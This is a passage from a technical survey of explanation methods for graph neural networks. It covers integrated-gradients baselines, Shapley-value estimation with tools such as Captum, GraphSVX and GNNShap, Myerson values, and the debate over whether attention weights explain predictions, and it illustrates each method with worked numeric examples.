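Direct comparisons of baselines on graphs are rare. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, tested three of them on three-layer GCNs. They set the features of the top-scored nodes to zero and measured how far the prediction fell. On four synthetic datasets, the results were:

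| Dataset | Zero baseline | Random baseline | Input plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House motif, similar nodes linked | −0.055 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| House motif, dissimilar nodes linked | −0.040 | 0.027 | 0.034 |
| Circle motif, similar nodes linked | −0.038 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Circle motif, dissimilar nodes linked | −0.177 | −0.061 | −0.024 |

A negative number means that the prediction became stronger without the supposedly important nodes. The zero baseline did worst on all four datasets, but the test is weak evidence about which baseline is best, because the scores in the last column did as well as any other version of IG even though their signs are largely random. The baseline in that column is the input plus random noise, so the difference x − x′ is only noise, and each feature's score is an average gradient times a random number. Until better comparisons exist, it is safer to compute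 the scores with two baselines and report the model's output at each.

### Fractional atoms and fixed links

With any of these baselines, nearly all of the path runs through inputs that describe no real graph. Halfway from a zero baseline, a carbon atom has 0.5 in the position for carbon. Halfway from a null graph, it is half carbon and half unspecified. No molecule contains such an atom, so the network was never trained on one. The gradients there depend on how the network happens to interpolate between real inputs, as with x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂. Matuszek and colleagues traced several wrong IG scores to such gradients.

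Simpson and colleagues object to the straight path for a related reason, calling it ill-posed because a graph is discrete and has no straight lines. This overstates the problem. The features are ordinary numbers, so the path and its integral are well defined, but the inputs along it may not mean anything. They instead use a walk through the graph that starts at a node as far as possible from the one to explain and follows the shortest paths back. At each step, the method multiplies the change in features from one node to the next by the gradient, so every stop uses the features of a real node. On the first three datasets in the table, the prediction fell by 0.023, 0.056 and 0.042, which is more than with any version of ordinary IG, by margins ranging from slight to clear. On the citation network Cora, IG with the noisy baseline did marginally better. The method also lacks ordinary completeness.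 If there are several shortest paths, the total counts the change in output once for each of them, so it no longer serves as a simple check on the scores.

The usual path also keeps the graph's edges fixed. A baseline with zero features therefore still has all the nodes and edges, and any effect of this structure on the baseline output f(x′) is not attributed to any node. In the path graph t – u – w without self-loops, for example, u has an IG score of zero for the same reason that it has zero saliency.

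Attention networks are a partial exception, because their attention weights depend on the features. When all features are zero, all neighbours get equal weights. The weights then move towards their real values along the path, and IG attributes the effect of this change to the nodes whose features caused it.

If edges have features, the path can include them too. For the drug-screening network mentioned earlier, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* set both the atom features and the atom-pair features to zero in the baseline. In one molecule, bonded pairs accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. Scaling bond features down to zero gradually removes the bonds in some networks but not in others. In most of the networks of Matuszek and colleagues, each message is multiplied by a term computed from the bond's features, so a bond with zero features carries no message.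 In a network that adds bond features to the message, the rest of the message would still be sent.

### Paths over edge weights

We can score edges by leaving the features at their real values and giving each edge a gate between 0 and 1. The path opens all the gates together, and the scores add up to the difference in the network's output between the intact graph and the graph with every gate closed. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that the gate can go in two places. It can act before the network computes its degree normalisation or attention, so that a half-open edge counts as half a neighbour. It can also multiply the finished message, so that the edge still counts as a full neighbour but transmits less.

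Suppose a target node averages its own feature and those of two neighbours, a and b. The target and b have the feature 0 and a has the feature 1, so the output is 1/3. The two gates give different scores:

| Position of the gate | Edge from a | Edge from b |
|---|---|---|
| On the finished message | 0.333 | 0 |
| Before normalisation | 0.441 | −0.108 |

Both rows add up to 1/3. The message from b is zero, so blocking it changes nothing. But b still dilutes the message from a, because the target divides by three instead of two, and only the gate before normalisation accounts for this. The gate's position makes no difference in a GIN with sum aggregation, where each neighbour's coefficient is always 1. In GCNs and in GATv2, a later version of the graph attention network, it can change the ranking.

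Edge paths avoid fractional atoms but introduce fractional bonds, and they also tend to underrate distant nodes. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) explains that partly open edges in the upper layers weaken the gradient that reaches the lower ones. If information has to cross three edges, the output contains the product of three gates, α³, and each edge gets a score of 1/3. A direct neighbour that contributes as much gets a score of 1 on its single edge. The same paper warns that a baseline without messages changes the graph's degree statistics, so the model may behave oddly there.

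### Designing the network so that the integral is exact

*A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the numerical error by changing the network instead of adding steps. Its framework, APEX, uses PolyGIN, a modified GIN whose output is a polynomial in the node features. PolyGIN replaces each ReLU with z + θz², where θ is learned, and replaces normalisation with multiplication by learned constants. Everything else in a GIN layer is already linear.

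Gauss–Legendre quadrature evaluates the gradient at m chosen positions along the path, and it computes the integral exactly if the gradient is a polynomial in α of degree up to 2m − 1. For the model x₁²x₂, the gradient for x₁ along the path is 2α², so two positions are enough. The gradient is 0.089 at α = 0.211 and 1.244 at α = 0.789, and the average is exactly 2/3. Two ordinary midpoints would give 0.625. This guarantee does not extend to a network with ReLUs, whose gradient can jump anywhere along the path, as it does at 0.4 in the toy model.

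Each PolyGIN block squares its input, which at most doubles the degree. With L blocks, the output has degree at most 2^L and its gradient has degree at most 2^L − 1, so 2^(L−1) positions are enough. The four-block networks in the experiments needed eight positions, and the error in the total fell to floating-point rounding error, as expected from the theory.

The restriction rules out ReLU, batch normalisation and softmax attention. The target output has to be a logit, since probabilities are not polynomials of the features. Deeper networks also need more positions, with 512 for ten blocks, and repeated squaring can make the values inside the network very large. On the five datasets tested, PolyGIN's accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of an ordinary GIN on four and 0.7 points above it on BACE, a set of drug-like molecules. PolyGIN sometimes took much longer to train, with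 800 passes through the data instead of 100 on the Mutagenicity dataset.

Feng and colleagues report that the nodes APEX identified had a larger effect on the prediction than those identified by five other explainers, including IG with 50 steps. That comparison tests the new network and the new integration method together. When they ran numerical IG on the same PolyGIN models, the results were nearly identical to those of APEX, as expected, since both methods compute the same quantity and 50 steps were evidently enough to approximate it well. Exact integration reduced computing time and removed the need to choose a number of steps, but it did not noticeably improve the choice of nodes. APEX still used a zero-feature baseline and left the links fixed.

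## Estimating Shapley values by sampling

While IG brings in all the nodes together gradually, the Shapley method adds whole nodes one at a time and credits each with the change in output when it joins. That change depends on which nodes are already present, so a node's Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. Even a small molecule has far too many orders to try, so explainers sample some at random.

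### Nodes as players

The method comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earned something together should divide it. Here the players are the n nodes of the graph. A coalition S is any set of nodes, and its worth ν(S) is the target output when only those nodes are present. There are several ways to make a node absent. For now, an absent node keeps its links but has zero features. The Shapley value of node v is

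φ_v = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [ν(S ∪ {v}) − ν(S)], summed over all coalitions S that do not contain v.

The bracketed term is v's marginal contribution, the change in output when v joins S. The fraction in front of it is the share of the n! orderings of the nodes in which exactly the nodes of S come before v.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the worth of the full graph minus the worth of the empty coalition. This is the property that IG's users call completeness.
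- Symmetry: two nodes that contribute equally to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a node that never changes the output scores zero.
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores.

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applies the rule to classifiers, with features as the players. It illustrates the rule with the expression "1 OR 1", where hiding either input alone changes nothing, as in the toy model. Shapley values also cover the case where both inputs are hidden, and they give the two inputs equal positive scores.

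For the toy model with features 1, 1 and 0.5, we can go through all six orders:

| Order | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Contribution of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |

The scores add up to 1, as the efficiency property requires. They are close to the IG scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but c's score is slightly lower because c contributes only when it comes first.

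Shapley values depend only on model outputs where each atom is either fully present or set to its baseline. With a zero baseline, both features therefore score 1/2 in the model x₁x₂ and in x₁²x₂. For x₁²x₂, IG gave 2/3 and 1/3.

### Sampling orders

A molecule with 30 atoms has about 10³² orders and about a billion coalitions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimate each player's score from m random orders. For a node v and a fixed baseline, the procedure is:

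1. Draw a random order of all the nodes.
2. Compute the output with only the nodes before v present.
3. Compute the output again with v added.
4. Record the difference.
5. Repeat m times and average the differences.

In the original version, each repetition also draws a random example, which supplies the values of the absent features.

Computing the output before and after adding each node takes two forward passes per node and order, or 6,000 passes for 30 atoms and 100 orders. *Shapley Value Sampling* in Captum, a library of explainers for PyTorch networks, needs about half as many. According to its source code, it adds the nodes of an order in turn and reuses each output as the "before" value for the next node. It therefore runs one pass per node and order plus one for the baseline, or 3,001 in total, compared with 100 for integrated gradients (IG) with 50 steps.

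The estimate is unbiased, and its standard error is the standard deviation of a single marginal contribution divided by √m. In the toy model, the standard deviations are about 0.45 for a and 0.24 for c, so 100 orders give standard errors of about 0.045 and 0.024. Halving these errors takes four times as many orders.

Captum samples only 25 orders by default, which leaves standard errors of 0.09 and 0.047. The true gap between a and c is 0.25, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.11, so c outranks a in roughly one run in a hundred. Nodes a and b should tie, but in most runs one comes out ahead by chance.

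For outputs between 0 and 1, Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that about 65,000 samples per player are enough in the worst case to get within 0.01 of the true value with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of players. For node a, whose variance is about 0.2, the same formula gives about 13,000. In their experiments on small synthetic datasets, about 1,000 samples gave reasonably small errors, and models that had learned little needed fewer. By contrast, when a model's output appears only if a whole motif is present, only the last motif node to join each order gets credit, so large motifs need many orders.

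Within one order, the contributions always add up to the output for the full graph minus the output for the baseline, so Captum's total is correct even after a single order. Checking the total can therefore reveal too few steps in IG, but not too few orders here. Captum returns the averages without standard errors. The simplest test is to repeat the run with new random orders and see whether the ranking changes.

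### Whole nodes or single features

By default, Captum treats each number in the input as a player. To make each node a player instead, the user has to pass a "feature mask" that puts all of a node's features in one group. Captum then gives every feature in the group the group's score. Adding up the scores of an atom's 110 features would therefore count the atom's score 110 times, which keeps the ranking the same but makes the total wrong.

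The GNN library PyTorch Geometric has a wrapper for Captum with the same default. According to the source code of *captum_explainer*, the wrapper accepts only node masks with a separate score for each feature, so a user who wants whole nodes as players still has to supply the grouping.

The choice of players can change the scores. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if atom v is nitrogen, v has two hydrogens, and atom w is carbon. With whole atoms as players, v and w are equally necessary and score 1/2 each. With single features as players, the three conditions score 1/3 each, so v gets 2/3 and w gets 1/3. Atom v ranks higher in the second case because the output depends on two features of v and only one of w.

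Treating single features as players also takes much more computation. Matuszek and colleagues raised the number of orders to 100 and otherwise kept Captum's defaults, so each of an atom's 110 features was a player. A 30-atom molecule then has 3,300 players from its atoms alone, and 100 orders take 330,000 forward passes. Most of these passes are wasted, because only 60 of the 3,300 features are nonzero and adding a zero feature changes nothing. Because of the computation required, they evaluated at most 100 molecules per class.

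### Zeroed features, average features or deleted nodes

An explainer can make a node absent by setting its features to zero, by setting them to an average, or by deleting the node together with its links. Take the earlier example of a target node that averages its own feature, 0, with those of two neighbours, a with the feature 1 and b with the feature 0. The output is 1/3. If the target is always present, the Shapley values of the neighbours are:

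| How a node is absent | Score of a | Score of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features set to zero | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Features set to the graph's average, 1/3 | 0.222 | −0.111 | 0.111 |
| Node and links deleted | 0.417 | −0.083 | 0.333 |

Replacing features with zero gives b a score of zero because its feature is already zero. Replacing them with the average gives b a negative score because its feature is below average. Deleting nodes also gives b a negative score because b dilutes the message from a, as it did with the gate before normalisation.

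Deleting absent nodes also gives credit to nodes that only pass messages on. On the path t – u – w without self-loops, where only w has a nonzero feature, zeroing the features of absent nodes gives u a Shapley value of zero, as saliency and IG did. If we delete absent nodes instead, the output is 0.5 when both u and w are present and 0 otherwise, so each scores 0.25.

Published methods differ on this choice. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) keeps the links and gives absent nodes the average of each feature over the graph, because GNNs trained on whole molecules perform poorly on isolated pieces. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) deletes links but makes an exception for distant nodes. If w is present without u, it restores a shortest path from w to the target and gives the nodes on it average features.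 On the path above, w then gets all the credit and u scores zero again.

In the hand-set networks of Matuszek and colleagues, zeroing a node's features is equivalent to deleting the node, because a node with zero features can neither send nor receive messages. The two methods differ in most trained GNNs, and both can create inputs unlike the training data. Zeroed or average features are better for measuring what a node's features contribute, and deletion is better if the measure should also include the node's role as a link.

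### Restricting the players to the receptive field

In a node-level prediction, nodes outside the receptive field score zero by the dummy axiom, so Duval and Malliaros leave them out of the game. This saves a lot of computation in a large citation network, where a two-layer GNN uses only a small part of the graph for each prediction.

The shortcut isn't always exact when we delete nodes. In the earlier one-layer GCN, a neighbour with nine links had a coefficient of 0.18. If we delete its eight other neighbours and recompute the coefficients, its coefficient rises to 0.41, even though those eight nodes are two steps from the target and outside the receptive field. To avoid this, an explainer can keep the original coefficients or include the nodes one step beyond the receptive field.

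In a graph-level prediction, the readout includes every node, so there is usually nothing to leave out.

### GraphSVX and GNNShap

GraphSVX replaces random orders with a regression. It evaluates the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a linear function to the results:

ν(S) ≈ φ_0 + Σ φ_v, summed over the nodes v in S.

If the fit includes all 2^n coalitions with suitable weights and matches the empty and full coalitions exactly, the coefficients φ_v are the Shapley values. In the toy model, this fit gives 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. With fewer coalitions the result is an estimate, but each evaluation helps estimate the scores of all nodes. The weights are largest for coalitions with very few or nearly all of the nodes, so GraphSVX samples those first.

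Akkas and Azad (2024), in *GNNShap*, argue that this leaves out useful information from medium-sized coalitions. Their method samples every size, though still more often at the extremes. The players are edges instead of nodes, and GNNShap discards edges whose messages can't reach the target in time, which removes 78 players on average for a two-layer GNN on Cora. It also evaluates many coalitions in parallel on a graphics processor. The results for 100 nodes of Cora were:

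| Explainer | Change in prediction without the lowest-scored 30% of edges | Change without the ten top-scored edges | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.021 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| GraphSVX | 0.074 | 0.178 | 908 |
| GraphSVX's sampling in GNNShap's software | 0.062 | 0.200 | 24 |
| GNNShap, 10,000 coalitions | 0.009 | 0.206 | 6.7 |

A good explainer should have a small number in the first column and a large one in the second. The comparison with the original GraphSVX is not quite fair, because GraphSVX used only 1,000 coalitions and its node scores had to be converted to edge scores. The third row is a better comparison, since it uses 10,000 coalitions and nearly the same software as GNNShap. It suggests that very small and very large coalitions are almost enough to find the most influential edges, but not to identify the unimportant ones, where this sampling did worse than saliency. Using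 50,000 coalitions instead of 10,000 barely changed GNNShap's results. The method does not guarantee how close its estimates are to the true Shapley values.

The sign of a Shapley score helps in choosing which edges to remove from a graph. An edge with a large negative score is influential, but removing it can help the model. Akkas and Azad (2025), in *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference*, averaged each edge's score over all the predictions that use it and removed the lowest-scored edges. On Cora, a GCN and a GAT each lost less than 2% accuracy after 80% of the edges were removed. The paper omits GraphSVX on the two larger datasets because it did not finish within ten hours.

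### Exact values from message passing

For some GNNs, sampling is unnecessary. GraphSHAP-IQ, the algorithm of Muschalik and colleagues, starts by splitting the output into interactions. The interaction of a set of nodes is the set's worth minus the interactions of all its smaller subsets. In the toy model, a and b are worth 1 each alone but also only 1 together, so their interaction is −1. Each node's Shapley value is its own interaction plus an equal share of every larger interaction that includes it. For a, this gives

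1 − 1/2 − 0.5/2 + 0.5/3 = 5/12,

where the terms come from a alone, a with b, a with c, and all three together.

The algorithm needs fewer evaluations because most interactions in a GNN are zero. A node's final representation depends only on its receptive field, so it can only contain interactions between nodes in that field. If the readout takes a sum or mean and the output layer is linear, combining these representations creates no new interactions. The algorithm therefore needs to evaluate only the coalitions that fit inside a single receptive field.

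In an unbranched chain of 30 atoms, there are 116 such coalitions for one layer, 432 for two and 1,600 for three. Evaluating all of them takes fewer passes than the 3,001 needed for 100 random orders, and the result has no sampling error. Real molecules have branches and rings, which make the receptive fields larger. For one 30-atom molecule, Muschalik and colleagues needed 7,693 evaluations instead of about a billion.

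Computation time grows exponentially with the size of the largest receptive field, so exact values become infeasible to compute for dense graphs and deep networks. GraphSHAP-IQ can then ignore interactions above a chosen size, which makes the result approximate. It also requires a linear readout and, for a classifier, must explain the logit. When Muschalik and colleagues replaced the linear readout with a small neural network, interactions appeared between nodes that shared no receptive field. The exact method doesn't apply to Matuszek and colleagues' networks because their readouts multiply or take a maximum.

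The interactions can also be informative in themselves. In a 21-atom molecule containing benzene, the largest positive interaction was among all six ring atoms. A single score per node can only divide this interaction equally among the six.

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) approximates the table of all 2^n coalition worths with a small block of numbers for each node, and does not use the linear readout. Blocks are connected when their nodes are linked, and the size of each connection limits how much information about interactions can cross that link. After fitting the blocks to a sample of coalitions, the method computes the Shapley values of the approximation exactly, without running the GNN again.

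On small molecules, where exact values are available, as few as 50 evaluations gave a cosine similarity to them above 0.99. With 50 evaluations, permutation sampling on a 30-atom molecule would not finish its second ordering of the atoms. However, a high cosine similarity mainly shows that the largest scores are right. If the true scores are 1, 0.1 and 0.05 and the estimates are 1, 0.05 and 0.1, the similarity is 0.998 even though two nodes have swapped places. The approximation also works best when interactions are mostly local. Heidari and Rabusseau suggest testing it on coalitions held back from the fit to check whether this assumption holds for a given graph.

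### Disconnected coalitions and the Myerson value

Most coalitions of nodes are not connected. In a chain of 30 atoms, only 465 of the roughly one billion coalitions are. Critics object that Shapley values average over the disconnected coalitions too, as if the links did not matter. *GStarX* (2022) illustrates the problem with a word that contributes positively together with "good" but is neutral on its own.

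One reply is to change the game so that only connected nodes can cooperate. The Myerson value, from a 1977 paper by Roger Myerson, splits each coalition into its connected pieces and defines its new worth as

ν_M(S) = Σ ν(C), summed over the connected pieces C of S.

The Myerson value of a node is its Shapley value in this new game. It is the only rule with two properties: the scores in each connected piece of the graph add up to that piece's worth, and removing a link changes the scores of its two ends by the same amount. If every node is linked to every other, all coalitions are connected, so the Myerson and Shapley values are the same (*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, 2024).

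The new game assumes that the effects of separate pieces add up, as *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) makes explicit. This is already true of a GNN if absent nodes are deleted (so separate pieces exchange no messages), the readout sums over the nodes, and the output layer is linear. The Myerson and Shapley values are then identical.

In other GNNs, the assumption can conflict with what the model does. Take a path a – u – b and a model with a nonlinear readout that outputs 1 whenever a and b are present, regardless of u. The Shapley values are 1/2 for a, 0 for u and 1/2 for b. In the Myerson game, a and b have a value of 0 together without u, so all three nodes score 1/3. The model never uses u, so u's score comes entirely from its position in the graph. The Myerson value suits questions about how nodes cooperate through their links, but the ordinary Shapley value is the safer choice for faithfulness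 to the model.

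## Turning attention weights into node scores

Attention weights take almost no extra computation, but only models with attention layers have them, which excludes GCN and GIN. Each weight belongs to one edge in one layer and one attention head, and these weights can be combined into node scores in several ways.

### How GAT and GATv2 compute the weights

In the graph attention network (GAT), Veličković and colleagues first compute a raw score for the edge from a sending node v to a receiving node t:

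e_tv = LeakyReLU(a · [W h_t, W h_v])

Here W is a learned matrix, the brackets join two vectors into one, and a is a learned vector. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. A softmax then turns the raw scores into attention weights:

α_tv = exp(e_tv) / Σ exp(e_tk), summed over t's neighbours k and t itself

The new representation of t is the weighted sum Σ α_tv · W h_v, passed through a nonlinearity. Most GATs run several copies of this calculation in parallel, called heads, each with its own W and a. A layer concatenates the heads' outputs, or averages them if it is the last layer.

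Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* that a GAT head ranks senders in the same order for every receiver. The vector a has two halves, one for each node, so the raw score is LeakyReLU(r_t + s_v), where r_t depends only on the receiver and s_v only on the sender. Neither LeakyReLU nor the softmax changes the order, so the sender with the largest s_v always gets the largest weight, and the receiver affects only how unequal the weights are. For example, if three senders have s = 1, 0 and −1, a receiver with r = 5 gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a receiver with r = −5 gives them 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27.

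Their revised layer, GATv2, applies a after the nonlinearity:

e_tv = a · LeakyReLU(W [h_t, h_v])

With GATv2, different receivers can rank the same senders differently. In one test, each receiver had to find the sender with the matching letter and copy that sender's number. A single-head GAT could not fit even the training data, while GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on the test data.

The fixed order limits what a GAT can learn, but it doesn't make the weights a wrong description of a trained GAT, which does multiply each message by its weight. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) cites the fixed order as one reason to distrust attention weights as explanations, but the practical consequence is narrower. If one node outranks another at one receiver, it does so at every receiver they share, so we learn little about any one prediction from the order.

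### From edges to nodes

The usual first step is to average the attention weights over heads. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, found that the weights of different heads were positively correlated, which supports averaging, though they compared only two heads at a time. (Graph transformers are attention networks in which nodes can also exchange messages without being linked.) Averaging counts every head equally, even one whose output later layers don't use.

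The next choice is whether to assign an edge's weight to its sender, its receiver or both. The weights entering a node sum to one, so assigning them to the receiver would give every node the same score. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026), which uses a GAT on image regions, scores each node by the sum of its outgoing weights. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues average the weights over layers and heads and assign half of each edge's weight to each end.

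These two rules rank nodes identically when we apply them to the same weights. Each node's incoming weights sum to 1, so half their sum adds 0.5 to every score, and the rest of the score is half the sum of the node's outgoing weights. This holds as long as we include the weight each node gives itself. Averaging a node's edge weights instead of summing them lowers the score of a node with many neighbours, because its incoming weights are small on average.

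Since each receiver's weights sum to one, a node's outgoing total (the sum of the weights its receivers assign to it) also depends on how many neighbours those receivers have. In a graph where a centre node is linked to three outer nodes and attention is spread equally, the centre assigns 0.25 to each of the four nodes, including itself, and each outer node assigns 0.5 to itself and 0.5 to the centre. The outgoing total is 1.75 for the centre and 0.75 for each outer node, so the centre ranks first although the attention layer has learned no preference.

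With several layers, we can average the weights over layers or multiply them along paths. El and colleagues multiply them. If t's weight on u is 0.5 in the second layer and u's weight on w is 0.8 in the first, the path from w to t has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In matrix form, we multiply the layers' attention matrices in order, and t's row of the product contains the scores. This is the same calculation as in the linear GCN, with attention matrices in place of S, so the path product is proportional to saliency if we hold the attention fixed and leave out the nonlinearities.

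Attention rollout, a method from language models, also multiplies attention matrices, but first replaces each matrix A with (A + I)/2. The identity matrix I represents residual connections, which add a node's old representation to its new one. *BiScale-GTR* (2026) uses rollout in a molecular graph transformer. It takes the scores from the row of a special token that represents the whole molecule, then maps the scores of molecular fragments back to their atoms.

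The path t – u – w shows how much these choices matter. Suppose we explain the prediction for t in a two-layer, single-head network with the same attention weights in both layers. Node t gives 0.5 to itself and 0.5 to u. Node u gives 0.1 to t, 0.1 to itself and 0.8 to w. Node w gives 0.5 to u and 0.5 to itself.

| Rule | t | u | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over layers, credit the sender | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
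| Average over layers, split each edge | 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Multiply along paths | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Rollout | 0.575 | 0.325 | 0.1 |

The two averages include weights that cannot affect t, such as the 0.5 that w gives itself. Multiplying along paths leaves those out. Rollout moves w from first place to last because the identity matrix shifts weight towards t itself. Adding the identity matrix is reasonable only if the network has residual connections, and even then the factor of one half assumes that the old representation and the attention output count equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden representations change.

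None of these rules produces class-specific scores, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for rollout. Attention scores are also never negative, so they cannot show that a node counted against the prediction. For transformers, Sarpong and Commey point to a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that starts from the score of one class.

### Weight, contribution and effect of removal

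A node's attention weight can differ from its contribution to the output even with one layer and one head, when there are no weights to combine across layers or heads. Suppose a head averages three nodes a, b and c. Their unnormalised weights, exp(e), are 6, 3 and 1, so their attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their values (the transformed features that the head averages) are 0, 1 and 4. The output is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.7.

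| Node | Attention weight | Value | Weight times value | Output without the node | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | +1.05 |
| b | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.57 | −0.13 |
| c | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.37 |

Attention weights rank the nodes a, b, c. Weight times value, which is each node's contribution to the output, reverses the order to c, b, a. If we instead delete each node in turn, recompute the softmax over the rest, and rank the nodes by how much the output changes, the order is a, c, b. Node a adds nothing to the sum but takes up 60% of the weight, so deleting it moves that weight to b and c and raises the output, which is the largest change of the three.

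The effect of deletion follows a simple formula:

change = α · (output − value) / (1 − α)

Deleting a node has no effect if its value equals the output, even when its attention weight is large, and a node with a small weight can matter a lot if its value is far from the average.

If we hold the attention weights fixed, a node's weight is exactly the gradient of the output with respect to that node's value, so raising c's value by 1 raises the output by 0.1. In this sense attention is a kind of saliency, and it has the same weakness of ignoring how large the value is. In a full GAT, a node's features also determine its weight, which adds a second term to the gradient. The output changes with a node's raw score e at a rate of α · (value − output), which is −0.42 for a, 0.09 for b and 0.33 for c. Raising a's raw score therefore lowers the output, which we couldn't tell from its attention weight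 alone.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing debated these questions before graph researchers did. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction faithfully, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both premises on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions, so each word's hidden state also reflects the words around it.

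To test the first premise, Jain and Wallace compared attention with two measures: the gradient at each word, with attention held fixed, and the change in output when they left the word out. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. The two measures generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect the BiLSTM causes the low agreement by mixing information from different words before attention is applied.

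The three-node head shows that τ can be low even when nothing is mixed beforehand. Jain and Wallace's gradient measure is in effect the size of gradient times input, which gives a, b and c scores of 0, 0.3 and 0.4 if the values are linear in the features. These scores have a τ of −1 with attention, and the scores from leaving nodes out have a τ of 1/3. A low τ therefore shows that attention measures something different from the other scores, but not which of them is right. Jain and Wallace say that neither comparison measure is the ground truth, and that many irrelevant words may add noise to τ.

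To test the second premise, they shuffled the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. In one negative film review, this changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of the original, or 0.05 for question answering, and often found almost completely different ones. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention away from them did change positive predictions.

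Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence for the first premise convincing but rejected the argument from the second. They say that a trained model's attention weights come from parameters that were trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

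They proposed four tests:

- They forced attention to be uniform and retrained the model. On two news datasets this hardly reduced F1 (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect), for example from 0.964 to 0.960, so these datasets say little about attention either way. On diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained eight models with different random seeds to see how much attention varies anyway. It varied little on film-review sentences but a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found there less surprising.
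- They gave the learned weights to a simple network that saw each word separately. On IMDb film reviews, its F1 was 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with uniform weights.
- They trained whole models to copy the original predictions with different attention. These models existed, with F1 scores as high as the originals', but their attention differed less than the weights Jain and Wallace had found for single texts. When the simple network used weights from such a model on IMDb, its F1 fell to 0.700. On an anaemia task, though, such weights worked as well as the originals.

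Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model's prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They add that their results should worry anyone who expects attention to provide the only faithful explanation.

The argument from alternative weights is a weaker objection to the faithfulness of attention weights than the mismatch between weights and values, which directly concerns the model we want to explain. In the three-node head, weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0 also give an output of 0.7, but this doesn't change how the actual head computes its output, or the fact that deleting node a would raise it to 1.75. Likewise, a second model with the same predictions and different attention may work differently. That is a problem only for someone who accepts implementation invariance, the axiom that models computing the same function must get the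 same scores. *The elephant in the interpretability room* adds the practical objection that if the aim is to score inputs faithfully, we might as well use a method designed to do that.

### What carries over to graphs

*Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) cites this dispute as a reason for caution about GNNs that rely on attention for interpretability. The concern about mixing applies directly, since message passing mixes information across nodes as a BiLSTM does across words. A weight applies to a neighbour's own features alone only in the first layer. Attention should therefore be easiest to interpret in a one-layer GAT, although the problem with values remains even there.

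Alternative weights may be easier to find on some graphs than in text. Linked papers in a citation network usually share a topic, so their values are likely to be similar. By the deletion formula, removing a node whose value is close to the output has little effect, and shifting weight among such nodes also changes little. El and colleagues found that different graph transformers reached similar accuracy with different attention patterns on graphs where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. When they let nodes exchange messages freely, the learned attention also tended not to follow the original graph's links. Because they compared different architectures, their results show that the task can be solved in several ways, but not that attention misdescribes any one model.

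We can easily repeat the uniform-attention test on a graph by training the same network with equal weights for all neighbours and comparing the accuracy. If accuracy doesn't fall, attention isn't necessary for the task, although a trained GAT may still depend on its attention weights.

### Weighting each edge by its path to the target

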